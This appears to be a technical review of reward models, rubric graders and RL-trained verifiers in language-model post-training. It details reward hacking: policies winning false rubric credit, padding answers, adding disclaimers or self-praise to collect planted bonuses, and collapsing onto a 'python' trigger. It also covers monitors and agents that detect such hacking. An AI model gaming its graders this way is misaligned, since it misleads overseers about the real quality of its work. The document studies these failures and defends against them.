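The 81.8% accuracy that the abstract gives for the reasoning models is one model's score in English. All three reasoning models are versions of RM-R1, and one that is the same size as the 81.8% model but built on a different starting model scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. Training a verifier to reason evidently doesn't guarantee accurate judgements. General reasoning ability didn't help the prompted judges either, as its correlation with their accuracy was only 0.08.

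The result for scalar models should also be read with caution. One of the four, AceMath-7B, was built for mathematics, and its English scores match those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. The best scalar model got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, which is far above chance and about the same as the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1's 62.5%, although Ying and colleagues describe the scalar models as no better than chance.

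Graders may still be able to identify the preferred response by its length in some pairs. Ying and colleagues say they matched the responses for length, but the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred English responses and 593 for the rejected ones. Closely matched pairs would have similar standard deviations.

Training data may explain much of the gap between the two kinds of reward model. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley-Terry model and a generative model, which writes out its judgement, to predict which of two stories people preferred. Both were 78% accurate. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. The LitBench labels come from Reddit votes, which Ying and colleagues point out also reflect popularity and timing, so they are less carefully controlled than those in WritingPreferenceBench. In *UniCreative*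 (2026), a generative grader that compares pairs of responses reached 80.7%, against about 78% for the best scalar models, but the generative grader was the project's own.

The scalar model DeepSeek-BTRM-27B scored 2 points higher than J1 at predicting human preferences in general chat. These results suggest that training a grader on people's choices about similar writing matters more than whether it reasons before it answers.

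### Why can a more accurate grader train a worse policy?

A grader's accuracy at picking the preferred response is a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy. Skywork beat the checklist in every RewardBench category with a published score for both, including 98.1 to 88.5 on reasoning, but the policy trained with the checklist followed instructions better. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

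*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) gives one explanation. A grader's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a poor, a fair or an excellent story. One grader scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, so it ranks the poor story above the fair one. After subtracting the mean, the excellent story gets an advantage of +0.01 from the accurate grader and +0.63 from the less accurate one, so training with the less accurate grader makes excellent stories more probable much faster.

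Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores vary too little. Accuracy still matters, because more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit. A perfectly accurate model is also always the best choice when a developer just generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

This explanation fits some training methods better than others. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes most of the difference between the two graders. The excellent story in the example would get about +1.22 from the accurate grader and +1.41 from the other. The spread of scores also can't explain the checklist result, which came from direct preference optimisation. That method uses only which response is better, so the gap between the two scores affects which pairs developers keep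 but not how the policy learns from them.

A better explanation there is that the test didn't match the training prompts. RewardBench includes questions about safety and reasoning, whereas the graders in the checklist study had to rank two answers from the same 7-billion-parameter model to ordinary user requests. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted the policy's improvement much better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement. The main experiments used another reward model as the ground truth for measuring improvement, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the policies. Developers choosing a grader would therefore learn more from a few hundred human labels on their own policy's responses than from a public ranking.

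The grader's own rewards are an even worse guide. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared policies trained against Qwen3-1.7B judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. Rewards rose faster with the judges that didn't reason. But when GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger model, graded the policies, the one trained with a reasoning judge peaked higher. Both kinds of policy got worse as training continued.

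### What have these comparisons left uncontrolled?

Many recent experiments compare different designs of a single kind of grader. *MatrixReward* (2026) tests rubric-based rewards. Its own pairwise method averaged 63.0 over four chat and writing benchmarks, another pairwise method averaged 61.8, and DAPO, which scored each response separately against a rubric, averaged 56.1. Jia and colleagues argue that scoring responses one at a time limits how finely a grader can distinguish between them. Rubric Curriculum RL also supports this, since pairwise comparison accounted for most of its improvement in fiction. An experiment that compares a pairwise verifier with a pointwise rubric may therefore measure the benefit of comparing responses, not of training the verifier.

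The categories of grader are becoming less distinct. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a rubric-based grader to recover human preferences, then uses the grader's single score to train a policy, much as one would use a Bradley-Terry model. If this grader does better than an ordinary reward model, the cause could be the rubric, the written judgement or the extra training.

Even experiments that use the same preference data may give one grader more information. In *RRC* (2026), the scalar models learned only which response people preferred, while the generative models also learned from people's written comparisons. Other studies change several factors at once. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares its policy with Rubicon-Preview, another policy trained with rubrics from the same starting model. The paper acknowledges that this is not a controlled test,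 because the data, rewards and training settings all differ.

The policies in the checklist and RLMT experiments have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and LLM judges score most of the chat and writing benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues included a blind human ranking, in which the policy that planned beat the one that didn't on 62% of prompts. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The ranking also tested the effect of planning rather than the choice of grader.

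Nearly all of these studies, including the one on VMR, tested a method the researchers had developed themselves. They had good reason to tune it carefully and less reason to look for the best competing reward model. The 24-point gap between ArmoRM and the newer Skywork model shows how much the choice of reward model can change the result.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the three graders

| | Preference-based reward model | Rubric-based grader | RL-trained verifier |
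|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Many choices between responses (237,000 pairs for DeepSeek-BTRM-27B) | None in the simplest version, but someone has to write the criteria | Pairs with a known ranking (22,000 for J1) |
| Cost per judgement | One pass through the model, with no text to write | Usually one mark per criterion, sometimes repeated | A written rationale, sometimes repeated |
| What a person can inspect | Only the score | The criteria, the weights and, if the judge records them, the marks | The rationale, which may not be the real basis for the verdict |
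| Best-documented weakness | Misses explicit instructions | Gives no credit for qualities that the criteria leave out | Detects errors better than it predicts taste |

Preference-based reward models need much less compute, because they read each response once and output a number. In the checklist study, grading the responses took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, while training the policy took about 3 hours. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent. Reward models can also learn preferences that nobody has put into words. People can often tell which of two condolence letters is warmer without being able to write a rule that would identify it, and their choices are enough to train the model.

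A rubric is easier to correct than a preference-based model. When Viswanathan and colleagues noticed the policy writing overviews instead of responses, they added one sentence to every checklist. With a preference-based model, they would have needed new pairs of responses and another round of training, and the model might still not have learned to penalize overviews.

An RL-trained verifier can choose its criteria after reading the response. Suppose a policy writes a story in reverse order. A rubric written in advance might penalise it for a confusing plot, while a verifier could check whether a reader can piece the events together and whether the reversal adds anything. This is most useful when good responses differ widely, as they do in fiction. But, as with the Open Rubric System, scores based on different criteria are hard to compare.

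## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect verifier?

The policy usually improves at first. Later, its reward may keep rising while the quality of its responses stalls or declines, because it has learned to write responses that the verifier overrates. With a rubric-based grader, this can happen because the judge gives credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet. It can also happen because the rubric leaves out something important, such as a penalty for false claims, in which case a judge that applies the rubric more accurately won't help.

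### Overoptimisation

Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for preference-based reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with another, the "gold" model, which they treated as the truth. The training score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

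gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training beyond that point makes the policy worse.

Later work tried to fix the reward model, for instance by combining several models or by separating out the part of the score that rewards length. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these fixes require training and running extra reward models. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reported that another approach, rubric-based rewards, substantially reduced overoptimisation, but experiments from 2026 show that it doesn't eliminate the problem.

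### Four training runs at Scale AI

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with GRPO, using rubrics from RubricHub. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other, with the same training settings. A reference panel of three frontier models graded saved versions of the policy but never supplied a reward, so the policy could not learn directly from the panel's grades. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker verifier because it agrees with the panel less often.

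In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward was still rising at the end, but the panel's reward for the same responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy's early gains were therefore real, but it later stopped improving.

The results split similarly on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues didn't use in training. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still above where it started. The paper says this decline erased 25% of the gain, but its figures give 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

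### The exploitation rate

A gap between the two rewards shows that the verifier overrates the policy, but some of that gap was there before training. To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at newly credited criteria. These are criteria that the training verifier accepts for the current version of the policy but rejected for the version 25 steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

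Suppose the latest version of a policy answers the question about sudden chest pain and earns three new credits, with weights of 5 for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining what to do while waiting, and 2 for listing warning signs. All three panel judges reject the credit for the waiting advice, and two of them reject the one for warning signs. Only a unanimous rejection counts, so the exploitation rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If a majority were enough, it would be 50%.

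| Verifier in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credit. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. These earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

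The rate is the share of new credit that is false, so it can rise even when false credits arrive no faster than before. This can happen once a policy has learned to meet the criteria it can genuinely meet, because few genuine credits are then left to gain. A rising rate is therefore good evidence that further training is no longer worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the policy is getting better at exploiting the verifier.

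Mahmoud and colleagues also call the rate a lower bound, because it requires all three judges to agree. It is a lower bound only if the judges' unanimous rejections are correct. The panel doesn't always agree with human experts, so some of the rejected credits may have been correct.

### How the verifiers were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 explain each verifier error in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into three groups. One medical criterion can illustrate all three. It requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

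| Error | Share | Response that the verifier might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | It says that plasma increases more than red cells but doesn't mention dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | It says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, and the verifier fills in the reason |
| Checking too loosely | 29.4% | It says that blood volume changes during pregnancy |

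The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one half of a two-part requirement.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same, and it barely changed between fields or during training. A developer who pays for a stronger verifier should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. The similar mix also means that one change to the criteria could help every verifier. For instance, splitting two-part criteria would keep a judge from overlooking one half, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

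The method may exaggerate the similarity. GPT-5.4 had instructions to describe only the logical structure of each failure and leave out the subject matter, so differences specific to medicine or science were unlikely to appear.

### When the rubric is incomplete

The exploitation rate stayed low and the HealthBench score held up in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, which suggested success, but the judges' preference reversed when they worked without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare the final policy's responses to 500 prompts with the untrained model's, both with and without the rubrics. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, and the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

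Without the rubrics, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's responses were about 5,800 characters long, up from 2,100, and covered more, but the judges liked them less.

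Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewards a response for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depends on avoiding something, such as a medical error or an invented detail. Training raised the share of "include" criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are easy to satisfy because a policy can add a line about consulting a doctor to any answer, however good or bad the rest is.

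This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. As a policy satisfied more of the "include" criteria for a prompt, its responses tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). The responses therefore seem to have contained more errors because they got longer, not because each claim was more likely to be false, though the extra errors could still harm a patient who acts on them.

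The conflict was milder in the same policy's responses to HealthBench prompts. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. But the policy had learned from RubricHub's rubrics in both cases, so this doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would prevent the decline.

Even without the rubrics, the judges' prompt included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that standard, but it penalises the kind of response that this training produced. A prompt that stressed thoroughness might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also relied only on models as judges.

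A better verifier still reduced the damage. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical model fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. For the science model, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run for each combination of field and verifier, so they can't say how much the results would vary between repeated runs. The variation can be large. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an LLM judge graded mathematics, and 5 of 10 runs that differed only in random seed collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

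### Knowing when to stop

If the policy gets worse after a certain point, a developer could stop training there. The training reward doesn't show where that point is, since it peaked at or near the end of all four runs. A developer could find it with a reference panel, but that takes three calls to expensive models for every response checked.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses when it can see the rubric and when it can't:

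gap = average per token of [ln(probability without the rubric) − ln(probability with the rubric)]

Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same without the rubric as with it.

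In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stalled or widened again midway through training, a sign of trouble that never appeared in the training reward. Response length doesn't explain this, because responses grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

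Stopping on time helped only slightly in these runs. For the three policy sizes trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping when the training reward peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

The signal also can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures whether the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end, although judges without the rubrics preferred the model from before training.

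### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, because the true quality of the responses is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature. If the feature is self-praise, a response scored 0.6 that contains it gets a total reward of 1.1, more than a response scored 0.9 without it. When the total reward rises while the first judge's score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the bonus.

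One study trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The biases favoured certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus for these features.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
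| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and poor responses contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means good responses contained it more often. The policy was slowest to exploit self-praise, which appeared mostly in poor responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut tends to appear in good responses, training that reinforces those responses also reinforces the shortcut, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus.

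Six runs are a small sample for this conclusion, and how often the feature appears probably matters too. Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking in two runs to the feature's rarity. An arithmetic experiment by Gupta and Joshi supports this. The damage from a planted error depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger, multiplied by how much reward it gained from it. A verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy never learned to exploit it.

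The planted biases made the policies worse. Training on health questions without a bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1%. But this damage can go undetected on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges responses to general requests, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bias scored 8.5.

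The last column of the table gives estimates of when hacking began, made by an AI agent that Wang and colleagues built to analyse training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared, and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread. The largest error, for format, is less serious than it looks because the shortcut spread slowly, and other reasonable definitions put its start as late as step 443.

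Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. A single response that ends by praising its own thoroughness may seem harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when nearly every response does it. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison tests how well the agent identifies when the hacking began but can't show how often it raises false alarms.

A planted bias is also easier to study than a natural one because it is a single feature with a large, fixed bonus, whereas a real judge has many small, overlapping biases. The judge that gives the clean score is itself a language model, and the experiment doesn't measure its biases.

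### Hiding part of the rubric

If a policy keeps exploiting the same few criteria, one remedy is to reward those criteria only at some training steps. Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, call their version rubric dropout. At each step, it ignores a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same subset for all 16 responses to a prompt, so GRPO still compares rewards based on the same criteria. The judge marks every criterion anyway, and Scale Labs (2026), the company's research site, promotes the method as a one-line fix with virtually no overhead.

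When rubric criteria are dropped at random, a response that leads on one criterion gets a noisier reward than a response with the same total lead spread over several. Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 4 points of rubric weight, one by gaining 4 on a single criterion and the other by gaining 1 on each of four. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1.

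Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, though they call the argument an intuition rather than an established mechanism. Their caution is sensible, because although dropout makes the reward for a trick less reliable, the trick still earns as much on average as the broad improvement.

Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much. The medical models answered the harder HealthBench questions, and the science models answered questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions with rubrics. The table shows the average scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

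| Policy | Field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller gains could be noise, but their consistency is encouraging. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little.

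Both 8-billion-parameter science policies declined after their peaks, which the table doesn't show. Without dropout, the policy reached 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. With 50% dropout, it reached 69.8% and fell to about 53%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would give a policy 10 points better than the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop. In the run without dropout, every late response hit the length limit, so part of the fall may come from answers being cut off.

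Dropping criteria at random works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward clear headings, 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a unit. They report better scores than with ordinary dropout in both fields and at every model size.

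Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, give more weight in training to criteria from which the current policy can still learn, in practice those on which its responses differ most. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, this method scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. One possible reason is that the policy's responses also differ on a criterion it has just begun to exploit, so the method may put extra weight on that criterion.

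### Letting a rule check what it can

Another remedy is to leave less for the judge to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. For example, if a criterion requires the response to say that the sales in a chart peaked in 2019, a language model extracts the year from the response and a program compares it with the stored answer. A judge grades only the criteria that no program can check.

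The extracting model doesn't see the stored answer, so it can't copy it. Neither model sees the image, because a judge that could read the chart might work out the year itself and credit a response that never mentions it. The same mistake, treating something implied as stated, made up about a third of the false credits at Scale AI. The method also gives no reward if a response fails an essential criterion.

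Yu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLVR on three training sets. It raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. They also report that hiding the answers and images reduced the credit wrongly given to failed responses. The benchmark gains are harder to interpret because the rubric also rewards intermediate steps that ordinary RLVR ignores, which could help even if the model was not exploiting the verifier.

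Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, charts and documents, where many criteria have a definite answer. A program could check the dead person's name in a letter of condolence, but a judge would still have to decide whether the letter is kind.

### Adding penalties

Neither dropout nor rule-based checking makes up for criteria missing from a rubric. If no criterion penalises padding, hiding half of the criteria won't discourage it. Yang and colleagues' tests probably couldn't detect this problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics.

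Mahmoud and colleagues list the obvious remedy, adding negative criteria, as a next step but didn't test it. They cite He and colleagues, who saw policies exploit a rubric verifier by adding long evaluations of their own answers. He and colleagues' method, RIFL, adds criteria against such exploits, but neither Scale AI study reports how much those criteria helped.

The closest measurement of the effect of penalties is in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. This is weak evidence against penalties. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight is for including content, so a policy could become much more concise and accurate without gaining many points.

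## Can a person check why the verifier decided as it did?

A person can only partly check why a verifier decided as it did. They can often recompute a reward and sometimes check each of the marks behind it, but a judge's written rationale is weak evidence of what led to its verdict. Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Several projects therefore reward the reasons too, usually using a meta-verifier, a model that checks a verifier's rationale instead of the original response.

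### Three meanings of "auditable"

A verifier can be auditable in at least three ways. This division doesn't come from the research literature, but it is useful because the evidence differs so much from one to the next.

Suppose a judge prefers one of two condolence letters and gives its personal detail as the reason. An auditor could check by arithmetic whether the reward follows from the recorded verdict. The auditor could also break the verdict into narrower claims, such as that the letter mentions a shared memory, and check each one against the text. It is hardest to establish that the stated reasons are sound and actually produced the verdict. The letter may contain more personal detail, but the judge may have chosen it because it was longer.

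| Verifier | Can someone recompute the reward? | Can a person check it part by part? | Are the reasons sound, and did they produce the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMR's matching rule | Yes, from the labels and the policy's choices | No, each pair has a single label | The label comes without reasons |
| Rubric with separate marks | Yes, from the recorded marks | Yes | The marks determine the reward, but the basis for each mark may be hidden |
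| Rubric with one overall score | Only by running the judge again | No | Unknown |
| Reasoning judge | Only by running the judge again | Sometimes, if it lists specific reasons | Only testing can tell |

When the grader is a model, whether other people can recompute a reward depends on what the developers publish. Li and colleagues argue that datasets graded this way should come with a full record of the judgement, including the criteria, the evidence, the judge's prompt and any disagreement between graders. They also want developers to release the examples used to calibrate the judge. Other people can use such a record to repeat the judgement, but if the original was wrong, the repeat may be wrong in the same way.

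### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as human experts. In one example, a user asks for ads for something called Tips. The ads should say that playing in advance relieves stress, and the user sets a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred response B. They noted that response A leaves out the name Tips, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

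OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the experts' four points, but o3-mini made none. It credited B for using emoji and clear labels and for saying that its ads were under 100 characters, without counting the characters in either response.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, call the share of expert reasons that a judge recovers its rationale consistency. They start with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences in writing. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate reasons and keeps only those that cite something specific. The judge lists its own reasons before giving a verdict, and another model scores how well they match the experts', from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the experts', so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. Then

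rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of expert reasons)

In the example, o3 scores 3/4 and o3-mini scores 0/4. Among 19 recent models, even the best recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in the reasons they gave. o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

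The choice of matching model hardly affected the scores, but a low score doesn't always mean that a judge reasoned badly. In the ads example, the user didn't say whether the limit of 100 applied to characters or words. Response A's four ads contain about 65 words in total, so A met the limit if it applied to words. A judge that counted words would lose credit even though its interpretation is defensible. Experts also notice different things, so a second expert probably wouldn't give all of the first one's reasons either.

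This problem is more serious for creative writing. Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed, so the creative-writing scores don't cover the examples on which readers disagreed.

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for judges that are right for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The judges in these experiments had learned shortcuts that often predict the label, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they were hiding a goal.

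### Rewarding the reasons too

Wang and colleagues then used GRPO to train two Qwen3 judges with a combined reward:

reward = rationale reward × verdict reward

The verdict reward is 1 or 0, as for J1. The rationale reward is higher when the judge recovers more of the experts' reasons and lists them early. For each of the judge's reasons that matches an expert's, a program calculates the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match. It adds these shares and divides the total by the number of expert reasons. With four expert reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its first and second match, it gets (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. A wrong verdict reduces the whole reward to 0.

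| Benchmark and judge | Verdict reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The combined reward raised the smaller judge's average score across the two benchmarks by 6.1 points and the larger judge's by 4.3. Most pairs in these benchmarks have a correct answer or contain a deliberate mistake, so the gains mainly concern errors that a judge can find. But scores on RM-Bench's chat pairs also rose, by 3.4 and 6.2 points.

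Rewarding only the verdict made the judge's reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency was 25% before training, 21% after training with the verdict reward, and 37% with the combined reward. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict reward and fell to almost zero under the combined one. Careful checking takes extra work and barely affects the 1 or 0 given for the verdict, so the judge learned to skip it.

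For creative writing, the combined reward did little more than prevent this decline. Rationale consistency was 23.9% before training, 16.8% after training on verdicts alone, and 25.3% after training with the combined reward. The judge learned to give the experts' reasons on the kinds of task in its training data, but little of that improvement carried over to stories.

Even so, the judge trained on both produced a better policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, that policy scored 69.1, compared with 62.0 for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, a difference within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements such as a word limit, which a judge that looks for specific evidence is more likely to check. If so, part of the gain in creative writing came from following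 instructions better.

Adding a false reason at the end of the list also doesn't lower the combined reward, because the program divides by the number of expert reasons, not by the number the judge gives. A judge could therefore add speculative criticisms, one of which might match an expert reason. Wang and colleagues tracked seven kinds of faulty reason, including vague and contradictory ones, but none covers a specific claim about a response that is false.

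Dropping the verdict from the reward doesn't work either. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole rationale

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward, which gives a judge 1 only if its verdict is right and a meta-verifier accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise. In one example, someone writes that they froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and offers a bulleted list of advice, while the other lectures the person about the brain and tells them to practise more. A judge that prefers the first reply for its bullet points gets 0, because the reference rationale gives empathy as the reason.

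Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose rationales fail the check. Judges with similar accuracy can differ on this measure. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3 the meta-verifier rejected the rationales for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising.

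They then trained judges of two sizes, with and without the rationale check, and used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks.

| Judge | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before judge training | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict reward only | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, before judge training | 40.0% | 59.1 |
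| 14B, verdict reward only | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 29.2% | 61.7 |

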